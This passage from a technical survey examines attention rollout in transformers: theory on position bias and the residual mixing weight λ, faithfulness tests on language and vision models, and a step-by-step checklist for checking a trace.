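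These assumptions keep the attention scores within a fixed range, so the softmax gives every visible token a weight of at least some ε > 0 in every layer. If $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the share of input token *j* at position *i* after *t* + 1 layers, then

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1 - (j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t \qquad \text{for } 1 < j \le i$$

where *C* is a constant between 0 and 1. The share of every token except the first therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, and the first token's share approaches 1.

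This happens because the *j* − 1 tokens before token *j* together receive at least (*j* − 1)ε of the weight in each later row. In every layer, at least that fraction of the remaining paths therefore moves to a position before *j* and cannot reach token *j* from there.

The theorem describes what happens as depth grows without limit, and its bound is loose for real models. With 256 tokens, ε can't exceed 1/256, because the last row divides a total weight of 1 among 256 tokens. After 32 layers, the bound on the second token's share is still about 0.89 times *C*. Uniform attention collapses much faster than this, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a collapse at ordinary depths.

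Wu and colleagues also proved versions of this result for two other masks. With a sliding-window mask, each position attends only to itself and a fixed number of tokens just before it. The trace still converges to the first token of the whole text, but more slowly, because information takes several layers to cross the text. With a window of 101 tokens, it takes ten layers to cross 1,000 tokens. With a prefix mask, every position can attend to all of the first *K* tokens. The trace converges to those *K* tokens as a group, and each keeps a positive share.

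### How positional encodings pull the other way

Many decoders encode word order in a way that favours nearby tokens. ALiBi, one such method, subtracts *m*(*i* − *j*) from the attention score between positions *i* and *j*, so the weights in a single layer fall exponentially with distance. Over several layers, the growing number of paths counteracts this. Wu and colleagues show that after *t* + 1 layers, the share of a token *x* positions back is, up to constant factors,

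$$\binom{t+x}{x} e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the paths, and the second is the penalty for distance. The product is largest at about $x = t/(e^m - 1)$. In a 32-layer network, the peak is 25 tokens back for *m* = 0.8 and 295 tokens back for *m* = 0.1. A deeper network moves the peak towards the start of the text, and a steeper penalty moves it towards the end. Most recent decoders use rotary encodings, which under some simplifying assumptions have a similar but much weaker effect.

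Experiments with small attention-only networks, which had to find the label of one item among eight, agreed with this. Deeper networks favoured early positions more, whichever position encoding they used, and ALiBi reduced this bias more than rotary encodings did. The networks did worst on the middle positions only when the answers in the training data had always been at the first or last position, so training data can also contribute to a bias towards both ends.

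### The U-shaped influence profile and measured λ

Trained language models don't show the predicted collapse. Their measured influence profile is often U-shaped, with the first and last tokens affecting the prediction more than those in the middle. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference between prediction and measurement to the residual connection, which the theorem leaves out and ordinary rollout gives a fixed weight of one half. They measure λ separately in each layer.

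Let $X^{(t-1)}$ be the table of vectors that enter the attention part of layer *t*, $\text{Attn}$ the output of attention, and $X^{(t)}$ their sum. The mixing weight is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X^{(t)} \rVert + \lVert \text{Attn} \rVert - \lVert X^{(t-1)} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X^{(t)} \rVert}$$

Each norm is the length of a table treated as one long vector. The formula is a Shapley value with two players, the residual connection and attention. The payoff is the length of their sum. The formula averages attention's own length and the length attention adds to the old vectors, then divides by the length of the sum.

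For example, suppose the old vectors have length 10 and the attention output has length 2. Then λ is 0.17 if they point in the same direction, 0.11 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. A simpler formula, which divides the length of the attention output by the sum of the two lengths, gives 0.17 in all three cases because it does not depend on direction.

Because the norms cover all positions at once, the very long first-token vectors that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found would dominate them in a 256-token text. As a result, λ might mostly reflect the first token and be too small for the others.

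### What determines the shape of the profile

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove three results about the last position's profile. They assume that for every *k*, earlier positions give at least as much of their attention to the first *k* tokens as later positions do. Attention averaged over many texts nearly satisfies this assumption, but attention on a single prompt may not. For instance, a late position may attend strongly to a name near the start while the positions before it give the name almost no attention.

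Under this assumption, because of the causal mask, adding a layer never lowers the combined share of the first *k* tokens. Lowering λ shifts weight towards recent tokens, because more of each position's content stays where it is. A positional encoding that favours recent tokens also shifts weight towards them.

These effects often, but not always, produce a U shape. In a three-token counterexample from the same paper, the last position gives 98 percent of its attention to the middle token, which gives 99 percent to itself. With moderate mixing, the middle token receives 84 percent of the trace.

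For unlimited depth, they replace the inevitable collapse with two cases that depend on the sum of λ over all layers. If the sum is finite, every position keeps part of its own token no matter how many layers are added. If it is infinite, the first token's share approaches 1 at every position. Collapse therefore occurs for any constant λ above zero and for λ = 1/*t* in layer *t*, but not for λ = 1/*t*². The assumptions are similar to those of Wu and colleagues, with an added limit on the positional bias.

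A real model has a finite number of layers, so its sum is always finite and the theorem can't show whether its trace is close to collapse. The sum is still useful because it equals the average number of attention steps on a path. In a model with nearly uniform attention, one can compare this average with the 7.1 steps needed to reach the first of 256 tokens.

### The test on ten language models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested measured values of λ on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Each model read 256-token texts from three datasets, which gives 30 combinations of model and dataset. For every text, they computed the gradient influence of each token on the probability of the predicted next token, then averaged these scores over the dataset to get one profile per combination.

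They compared profiles using the normalized Wasserstein distance. If $F_p(k)$ and $F_q(k)$ are the combined shares of the first *k* tokens in two profiles, the distance is

$$W = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \left| F_p(k) - F_q(k) \right|$$

The table gives the distance between the rollout profile and the profile of measured influence. This distance is how far weight has to move, on average, to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The first two rows give averages, and the last two each give the result for a single model on Wikipedia text.

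| Comparison | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient influence, 256 tokens, all 30 combinations | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Blank-out, 256 tokens, ten models | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Gradient influence, 2,048 tokens, BLOOM-7B | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Gradient influence, 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

The remaining error is small, given that the blank-out and gradient profiles differ from each other by 0.06 on average. A profile that gives every token an equal share can be at most 0.5 away from any other profile, so it would also have beaten the other two settings, which averaged 0.60 and 0.62. The improvement over those settings is therefore less impressive than it looks. On longer texts, λ = 0.5 did nearly as well as measured λ for some of the shallower ALiBi models, such as BLOOM-7B.

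The formula for λ also matters. On one of the three collections, the simpler formula that ignores direction had an average distance of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the Shapley formula. The simpler formula was worse for all five models with rotary encodings but better for three of the five ALiBi models.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also multiplied the output of attention by 0.8 or 1.2 in every layer of six models and used rollout to predict how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change. They predicted the direction of the change correctly in all 24 comparisons, though four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted changes were usually too large. For MPT-7B with weaker attention, they predicted that the influence of the last 26 tokens would rise by 8.9 percentage points, but it rose by 1.6. The prediction held the vectors and attention weights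 in later layers fixed, although changing the attention output changes them too.

### Corpus averages are not traces of single texts

All these profiles are averages over a collection of texts, so they show which positions tend to matter but can't identify the words that mattered in a particular text. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty, so apart from λ, the resulting profile is the same for every text of a given length.

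They couldn't do this for rotary encodings, because removing the content from the rotated queries and keys would also remove the positional signal. Instead, they measured how much each token contributes to the output of attention, using its value vector and the output matrix as ALTI does, and averaged these contributions over the collection. They used the resulting matrices for all three settings of λ, so the figures for λ = 0.5 are not scores for the original rollout, and the good results for measured λ also depend on the value vectors.

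### The profile before training

Chowdhury (2026, *Lost in the Middle at Birth*) objects that measuring λ in trained models can't separate the effects of architecture and training. Chowdhury instead analyses untrained models, whose attention is nearly uniform over the visible tokens, and uses the same λ in every layer.

For a long text, let *x* be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After *H* layers of attention without a residual connection, the density of the last position's profile is

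$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

One layer gives a flat profile, and each further layer moves weight towards the start. The residual connection turns the profile into a mixture over the number of attention steps, *r*:

$$\rho(x) = (1-\lambda)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\lambda^r(1-\lambda)^{H-r}\,\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{r-1}$$

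The first term is a spike at the last token, whose own content reaches the top through the residual connection alone. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model reading 2,048 tokens, gradient influence closely matched this theory, with a rank correlation of 0.99 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02. Removing the rotary encodings made almost no difference. A U shape can therefore exist before training and without positional encoding.

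Chowdhury describes the middle of the text as a dead zone, where a token's influence shrinks factorially with depth. This is true of the formula without the residual connection, but the full formula depends heavily on λ. With 24 layers, a token halfway through the text has 46 percent of an equal share if λ = 0.1, and about 0.01 percent if λ = 0.5. The theory doesn't determine λ, so λ has to be measured.

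Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that this formula gives a profile that falls steadily and then jumps at the last token, whereas trained models have a broad rise over many recent tokens. Chowdhury's measurements partly support this, since training spread the final jump over the last 10 to 15 percent of the text. Unlike the untrained model, the trained model also had sharp peaks of influence where one document ended and another began. Averaging over texts with boundaries in different places would smooth out these peaks.

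The objection about training matters much less for tracing than for explaining where the U shape comes from, because someone tracing a trained model needs that model's λ.

### Routing and influence on the prediction

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) raise a different objection in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. They argue that rollout shows how attention routes information but not how much each position contributes to the prediction. They measured that contribution with layer conductance, a gradient method that gradually changes the input from zero embeddings to the real text. At a given layer, it adds up how much the resulting changes in each position's vector affect the score of the next token.

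One experiment tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B by moving a ten-word window through eight texts so that each word appeared at every position. In the early layers, the last two positions had about 30 to 40 percent of the total importance, compared with 20 percent under an equal split. Their share rose with depth until the last position had almost all the importance. The first two positions had more than 25 percent in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but less in the higher layers. Shuffling the words of a text barely changed how importance was distributed across positions. Windows of 50 words gave similar results, with a deeper dip in importance in the middle.

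These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that each added layer favours early tokens, because the two methods cover different parts of the model. Rollout at layer 10 traces that layer's vectors down to the input, while conductance at layer 10 measures how those vectors affect the output. The prediction uses only the last position's final vector, so conductance in the top layer has to concentrate at that position, even though the vector may still contain a lot of information from the first token. Multiplying only the attention matrices *above* layer 10 would give a closer comparison with conductance, and that product also concentrates on the last position as the starting layer approaches the top.

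The objection still holds for single texts, because rollout doesn't include the part of the model that turns the last vector into a prediction. The close match with gradient influence in the ten-model test shows only that the average profiles agree.

### Tracing a single prompt

On single prompts, ordinary rollout can mostly reflect word order. Jin and colleagues replaced selected tokens in 576 prompts for four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and recorded how the answer's score changed. The change was nearly independent of the token's position, but rollout with λ = 0.5 consistently gave earlier tokens higher scores. The rank correlation between rollout scores and closeness to the answer was between −0.54 and −0.91. Attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts.

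A decoder predicts each token from the position before it, so a trace for the first token of an answer should start from the row of the last prompt token. The answer token's own row applies to the prediction of the token after it.

The next step is to measure λ in each layer during the same forward pass. The first token's vector may be unusually long, so it is safer to measure λ separately at each position, or at least to leave out that token. If the two formulas for λ lead to different rankings, the trace is too sensitive to the choice of formula to support a conclusion. Matrices built from value vectors, such as ALTI's, also avoid giving a large share to a first token that contributes little.

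Even with a good λ, the shares need to be compared with what position alone would produce. One way to do this, which follows Abnar and Zuidema's advice to normalize, is to compute rollout with uniform causal attention, using the same number of layers and the same λ, and divide the real shares by the resulting ones. The published correction for attention flow doesn't serve this purpose because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

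For example, suppose a three-layer model with λ = 0.5 has uniform causal attention except in layer 2, where the last position gives the three tokens weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.395 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Uniform reference | 0.453 | 0.251 | 0.296 |
| Ratio | 0.87 | 1.26 | 0.98 |

Rollout ranks the first token highest, even though the only selective layer favours the second. The ratio shows this preference. The average rollout over many other prompts of the same length may be a better reference, because it also includes the effects of positional encoding and attention sinks. Ratios are unreliable where the reference share is close to zero, so it helps to show the original shares as well.

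For plotting, Liang and colleagues set to zero every value more than three standard deviations above its row's average. This makes the other tokens visible, but it doesn't correct the remaining bias towards early tokens. It can also hide a token that matters.

Scoring each token by its single best route makes the number of routes matter less. Jin and colleagues' method, RIFT, uses the same averaged matrices as rollout but treats the inverse of each weight as a resistance. It adds up the resistances along each route and scores the token by the inverse of the smallest total. In the twelve-layer, three-token example with λ = 0.5, rollout gives the first token about 20 times the share of the second, while the first token's RIFT score is only 1.2 times as high. The average rank correlation between RIFT scores and the measured effect of replacing tokens ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across their datasets,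 and RIFT beat rollout on every dataset.

RIFT took at most 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on one processor thread, so running it alongside rollout adds little time. If both methods highlight the same token, the number of routes is less likely to explain the result. If only rollout highlights it, and the token is near the start of the prompt, its position is the more likely explanation.

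## Testing the traced scores against changes in the model's output

Researchers judge a trace in three main ways. They compare its token ranking with blank-out or gradient scores, delete tokens in order of their traced scores and record how the output changes, or measure the trace's overlap with evidence that people have marked. Rollout does better than raw attention on several of these tests, but in some language models it does worse than a random ranking.

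### What each kind of test measures

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same tokens. If $d_i$ is the difference between token *i*'s ranks in the two lists and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. It weights every rank equally. For the five words of "the key to the cabinets", a trace scores 0.9 whether it swaps the two most important words or the two least important, though only the first mistake would mislead a reader. Faults in the reference measure also affect the correlation. For example, blank-out does not detect a word's influence when another word has the same effect.

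Deletion tests can detect redundant pairs of words because they remove tokens cumulatively. Suppose a classifier gives a review containing "dreadful" and "pathetic" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Removing either word alone lowers the probability to 0.93, so blank-out gives each word a score of only 0.02. If a trace ranks both words at the top, the deletion test removes them first, and the probability falls to 0.40 after two deletions.

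The usual summary of a deletion test is the area under the curve of probability, or accuracy, against the share of the input deleted. Good scores give a small area when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted first and a large area when the lowest-scoring tokens are. Subtracting the first area from the second gives a single measure, which is about zero if the tokens are ranked at random. These tests check only the order of the scores, not their sizes, and the later deletions act on an input that is already badly damaged. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) instead proposes edits that flip the output while keeping the text similar to the model's normal input.

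Comparing the traced scores with evidence marked by humans avoids the need for damaged inputs, but the result depends on the model as well as the trace. If a model recognizes boats by the water around them, a correct trace will highlight the water and overlap poorly with a human's outline of the boat.

### The 2020 correlation tests

Abnar and Zuidema used 2,000 test sentences from the verb-number task. For each layer, they correlated the CLS token's scores for the input tokens with those tokens' influence, as measured by blank-out and by gradients. The table gives the average correlations.

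| Reference and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out: raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out: rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out: flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients: raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradients: rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
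| Gradients: flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The classifier uses the layer-6 vector, so the last column matters most. In that column, rollout and flow agree with the blank-out scores clearly better than raw attention does, and with the gradient scores better by a smaller margin. In layers 3 and 4, raw attention is almost unrelated to a token's importance, as one would expect if its weights connect vectors that already mix many tokens.

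However, raw attention in layer 1 has a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out on this task, almost the same as rollout through all six layers. Its weights fall directly on input tokens, so one row of them indicates the important words without any tracing.

The first column also shows how much the CLS token affects these results. In the CLS row, averaging with the identity matrix can't change the order of the other tokens, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from CLS moving up the ranking. One token can have that much influence in a short sentence. For example, moving one token from the bottom to the top of a list of 15 lowers a perfect correlation to 0.63.

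Some of rollout's improvement with depth may therefore come from the falling share of the CLS token's own embedding. Repeating the test without CLS would show how much of the improvement comes from the words' scores.

The correlations also vary widely between sentences. With blank-out, their standard deviation in layer 6 is 0.24 for rollout, 0.22 for flow and 0.39 for raw attention. The averages are precise because there are 2,000 sentences, so chance doesn't explain rollout's advantage over raw attention. But a good average is weak support for any single heat map, because a sentence one standard deviation below rollout's average has a correlation of only 0.47 with blank-out and 0.23 with gradients.

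Abnar and Zuidema conclude that attention flow is more reliable than attention rollout. In layer 6, only the gradient comparison supports this, since the two methods score nearly the same on blank-out.

Another example is a sentence that the model got wrong, "here the NNS differ in that the female", where NNS stands for a plural noun. Rollout and flow both gave this noun a high score, although it isn't the subject of the missing verb. Replacing it with a singular proper noun flipped the model's decision, which shows that the noun affected that decision. The heat map alone could not have shown this.

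### DistilBERT and the pronoun examples

The results were much weaker for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 examples from the SST-2 sentiment dataset. In the last layer, the average correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. No method exceeded 0.14 in any layer that Abnar and Zuidema report. The standard deviations were about 0.2, so 100 examples are too few to rank the three methods with confidence.

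DistilBERT has six layers, like the verb model, so depth alone can't explain the difference. The task may be part of the reason, because a verb's number usually depends on one noun, while the sentiment of a review can depend on several words and how they combine. Modarressi and colleagues later found a negative correlation for rollout on the same dataset with the larger BERT, using a slightly different gradient score.

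In the last test in the 2020 paper, Abnar and Zuidema examined which person BERT connects with a masked pronoun. They compared the two candidates' scores, traced from the mask, with BERT's probabilities for "his" and "her". For "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", rollout and flow matched BERT's prediction, but raw attention in the last layer did not. For "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", only flow matched the prediction.

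Two sentences can illustrate a method but are too few to establish how often it works. The first is also ambiguous because the author could be a woman, so a model that predicted "her" might have connected the pronoun with either person.

### Making the trace depend on the answer

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf try to fix two of rollout's limitations. Rollout's map doesn't depend on the answer, and it doesn't separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. They also point out that the 2020 tests compared rollout only with raw attention and took the reference scores from the same network.

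Their method keeps rollout's multiplication but changes the matrices. For a target class *t*, the matrix of layer *l* is

$$\bar{A}_l = I + \text{mean over heads of } \big(\nabla A_l \odot R_l\big)^+$$

and the trace is the product $\bar{A}_L \cdots \bar{A}_1$. Here $\nabla A_l$ holds the derivative of the class score with respect to each attention weight, and $R_l$ holds the relevance of each weight. The plus sign means that negative products become zero. The rows no longer sum to 1, so the scores rank the tokens but don't divide the vector into shares.

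Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes relevance by starting with a value of 1 at the target class and working backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Residual connections can make this unstable. If one path contributes 1,000 and the other −999, their sum is 1, so dividing a relevance of 1 proportionally gives the paths relevances of 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale these relevances so that neither path's total exceeds the relevance being divided. In this example, each path gets about half.

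A later version by the same team, gradient-weighted rollout, drops the relevance and multiplies attention by its gradient alone. Suppose a classifier's CLS token gives "dreadful" an attention weight of 0.5 and "charming" 0.3, and the gradients of the "negative" score are 2 and −1. The products are 1.0 and −0.3, so the map for "negative" keeps only "dreadful". If the gradients of the "positive" score are −2 and 1, the map for "positive" keeps only "charming". Ordinary rollout gives "dreadful" the higher score in both cases.

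Because negative products are set to zero, a single map never shows the evidence against its class. The user has to compute a second map for the competing class and compare the two.

### Results on ImageNet

Chefer and colleagues tested the relevance-weighted method on ViT-base, an image transformer that classifies from a CLS token. For the deletion tests, they removed 10 to 90 percent of the pixels from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and measured the model's accuracy. For segmentation, they compared the maps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 images. Overlap is the area the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. All figures are percentages.

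| Method | Most relevant pixels deleted first (lower is better) | Least relevant pixels deleted first (higher is better) | Segmentation overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Gradient and relevance weighting, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| The same weighting, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |

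Rollout achieves more than half of the new method's improvement over raw attention on every measure, without using gradients. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices therefore helps a lot when only attention weights are available.

Combining the layers helps much less once the weights reflect the class. Using only the last layer makes the result 1 point worse on the first deletion test and 2 points worse on overlap. Leaving out the gradient while keeping the multiplication and the relevance has about the same effect, with an overlap of 59.88 percent. But the choice of layer matters, since using a single layer near the input gives an overlap of only 39.06 percent.

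Explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one improved the first deletion score further, to 16.04. Rollout can't benefit from this information.

Chefer and colleagues also used film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justify the rating. They took the 10 to 80 tokens that each method scored highest for BERT and measured how well they matched these passages. The new method did better than rollout and the other methods at every number of tokens. But people mark whole phrases, while a model may use only one word of each, so a close match isn't direct evidence of how BERT reached its decision.

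### Later tests on language models

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) compared rollout with several other methods on images and text. For ViT-B-16 and LLaMa 2-7b, they replaced tokens in order of their scores, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, they used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the marked answer.

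| Method | ViT, ImageNet | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, next word on Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD | Flan-T5, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

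Rollout is useful on the image model but worse than random on LLaMa 2, where its score is negative. A negative score means that replacing the tokens rollout ranked highest changed the output less than replacing those it ranked lowest. Poor settings probably don't explain this result, since Achtibat and colleagues tuned the rollout methods on part of the data.

The causal mask is a likely cause of rollout's low scores. Rollout favours the first tokens of a text, but predicting the next word often depends on recent ones, and rollout scored worst on the Wikipedia task. The close agreement that Herasimchyk and colleagues found with measured λ is compatible with this explanation, because they compared average profiles by position, not words in single texts.

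But the causal mask can't be the only reason rollout fails, because rollout also found the answer no more often than chance in Flan-T5, which processes the question and passage with an encoder that has no causal mask. Weighting the same kind of trace by gradients raised the success rate from 2 to 94 percent. Rollout seems to fail on these questions mainly because it has no information about which answer it should explain.

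Zhao and Shan (2024) reached a similar result in *ReAGent* with six GPT and OPT models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The models continued biographies, answered questions about short stories and completed sentences that depend on an earlier word. The tests randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero, with probabilities that depend on the token's score. One test mostly removes the important tokens, and the other mostly keeps them. Each result is the logarithm of the ratio between the ranking's score on the test and a random ranking's score, so zero means no better than random.

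Averaged over the models, rollout scored between 0.05 and 0.21 when mainly the important tokens were removed, and between −0.10 and −0.02 when mainly the important tokens were kept. Integrated gradients scored 1.38 to 1.87 on the removal test. Averaging raw attention over all layers scored 2.16 on the stories and 1.18 on the biographies, far above rollout, but −0.28 on the sentence completions. Multiplying attention across layers, as rollout does, therefore made it less informative than averaging on two of the three tasks.

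Zhao and Shan's own method, ReAGent, scored 1.98 to 5.40 on the same test. ReAGent replaces groups of tokens with plausible alternatives and records how the probability of the next word changes. The test also measures how the output changes when tokens are altered, so it probably favours ReAGent over methods that never alter the input.

The test can also favor a method that assigns larger scores overall, even if its ranking is no better, because that method can remove more of the text and so change the output more. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes comparing methods only when they keep the same amount of the input.

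An additional experiment with a 354-million-parameter GPT-2 avoids this weakness by selecting the same number of tokens for every method. One of its texts mentions a flight to Japan, continues with an irrelevant sentence about a dream, and ends with "I was staying in the capital". The model should use "Japan" to predict "Tokyo". Rollout avoided the irrelevant sentence in 93.0 percent of cases, the best result of any method, but it selected the word that the answer depends on in only 35.7 percent, compared with 89.8 percent for raw attention in the last layer.

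These two figures are consistent with a trace that concentrates on the start of the text. An irrelevant sentence in the middle would then score low because of its position rather than its irrelevance, and the useful word would often score low too.

Rollout is also weak outside ordinary language. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested models of gene activity by masking the genes with the highest attribution scores. In three comparisons, rollout's faithfulness scores were 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885, while LRP with the AttnLRP rules scored 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140.

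### Later tests on image models

In tests that delete image patches, rollout usually beats chance, but newer methods do better. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed 196 patches one by one, both from highest score to lowest and from lowest to highest. On ImageNet, the area between the two resulting curves, where larger is better, was 0.27 for rollout and 0.34 to 0.38 for three other methods. In a two-class test on VOC images, rollout reached only 0.15, while the others reached 0.40 to 0.46. The gap may be larger in this test because a high score depends on separating the two classes, which rollout can't do.

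In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found even weaker results for rollout. They compared 13 methods on eight image models, using 1,000 images, but could apply rollout only to ViT-B/16 because the other models have no CLS token whose attention covers the whole image. One test checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. Rollout succeeded for 64 percent of images, barely more than the 61 percent for a random point, while AttnLRP succeeded for 83 percent.

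This appears to conflict with rollout's 55 percent segmentation overlap in the earlier ImageNet test, but overlap uses a large part of the map, while the box test uses only its peak. If a background patch acts as an attention sink, the peak can fall there even when the rest of the map covers the object reasonably well. The two teams also used different images and may have used differently trained versions of the model, so the sink is only one possible explanation.

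Rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods Nishankar and colleagues tested on ViT-B/16. When they changed the images slightly, its sensitivity score was 0.090, compared with 0.186 for the next most stable method and 0.926 for AttnLRP. But they describe its maps as nearly flat, and a map that never changes would be perfectly stable. Stability is useful only if the map also changes when the relevant part of the image does.

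On a test that deletes pixels step by step, rollout scored −0.120, the lowest of all the methods on this model. The best method scored only 0.089. Faithfulness correlation, another common measure, couldn't distinguish the methods because their averages were all between −0.072 and 0.085, while results for individual images had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25. Rollout's −0.023 on that measure is therefore not evidence against it.

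### A task on which rollout does well

The most favourable recent result for rollout is in Jia, Zhao and Li's *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). They trained models to classify defects on silicon wafers from small maps that mark each chip as working or faulty. For a 12-layer image transformer, they tested three methods of ranking pixels by deleting the highest-ranked pixels first and tracking the model's probability. The area under the probability curve, which is smaller when the probability falls faster, was 0.211 for rollout, 0.367 for the CLS token's attention in the last layer, and 0.492 for Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by their gradients. In a separate run, rollout scored 0.221 and a random order scored 0.480.

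Rollout and last-layer attention use the same model and the same kind of weights, so multiplying the attention weights across layers seems to have helped. The result was consistent across three training runs. The advantage over Grad-CAM on other architectures also remained when Jia and colleagues kept only images that every model classified correctly.

Several features of the task may favour rollout. The model is an encoder that classifies from CLS, trained from scratch on the wafer maps, so its attention could specialize in finding defects. Many defects form compact clusters that provide most of the evidence for the class. Rollout's map doesn't depend on the class, but this matters less when an image contains little evidence for any other class. Rollout did best on defects at the centre of the wafer, with an area of 0.073, and worst on wafers without defects, with 0.593.

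Even here, RISE did better than rollout, with an area of 0.093 on the same transformer. It runs the model on 4,000 copies of the image with random parts covered, and scores each pixel by how confident the model is when that pixel is visible. RISE measures the output directly, but rollout needs only one forward pass.

The ranking changed on MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial objects and textures, where Jia and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to recognize defective items. Rollout's deletion area was 0.770, worse than RISE at 0.656 but better than last-layer attention at 0.857. Rollout's area was also the worst among the standard pairings of a model with an explanation method. Yet its maps overlapped best with the true defects, scoring 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on three other models.

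High overlap with poor deletion scores could mean that the transformer attends to the defect but its output depends partly on something else. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the transformer was also less accurate than the other models and Jia and colleagues trained each model only once. It does show that neither test can substitute for the other.

### How the replacement value changes the ranking

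Deletion tests must replace the deleted content with something. Jia and colleagues first set the pixels to zero, which on a wafer map means no chip at that point. When they blurred the pixels instead, the area for rollout rose from 0.221 to 0.693. Grad-CAM on one convolutional network had been well behind rollout with zeroed pixels, but with blurring it was the best pairing, at 0.559.

Their explanation is that blurring leaves traces of a compact defect in the surrounding pixels. A map that highlights exactly the defect may score badly because blurring the defect does not remove the evidence of it. Setting pixels to zero has the opposite problem in a photograph, where black patches may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

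*Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested this more broadly, with nine replacement values and 6,000 explanations of an image transformer. The ranking of the methods changed so much between replacement values that the paper describes deletion as too dependent on them to be reliable. Insertion, which starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, was only slightly more stable.

*ICE* (2026) found that results for text also depend on how one removes tokens, in several languages and for both attention and gradient scores. The effects it measured were much smaller on long texts, below 2.1 percent for the IMDB film reviews compared with 11.8 percent for the short reviews in SST-2. A near-tie between two methods on long documents may therefore mean that the test isn't sensitive enough.

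For this reason, small differences between published scores deserve little weight. The evidence that rollout fails on language models is more convincing, because the failure appears across different models, tasks and ways of altering the input, and also in tests that alter nothing.

### A procedure for checking a trace

The following checks require access to the model but no human annotations. They are best run on a few hundred inputs, with both the average and the spread reported, before anyone relies on the map for a single input.

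1. Decide what the trace should explain. If the question is why the model preferred one answer to another, compute gradient-weighted rollout for both answers.
2. Remove CLS, separators and other special tokens from the ranking. Otherwise, the score of one token that represents no word can change the correlation substantially.
3. Compare the trace with simple alternatives: a random order, raw attention in the first and last layers, and, in a left-to-right model, a ranking by position alone. If the trace doesn't beat them, the multiplication across layers has added nothing useful for this task.
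4. Delete tokens in both orders, using at least two kinds of replacement. For text, these could be a mask symbol and plausible words predicted from the context. Treat the ranking of the methods as unsettled if it depends on the replacement.
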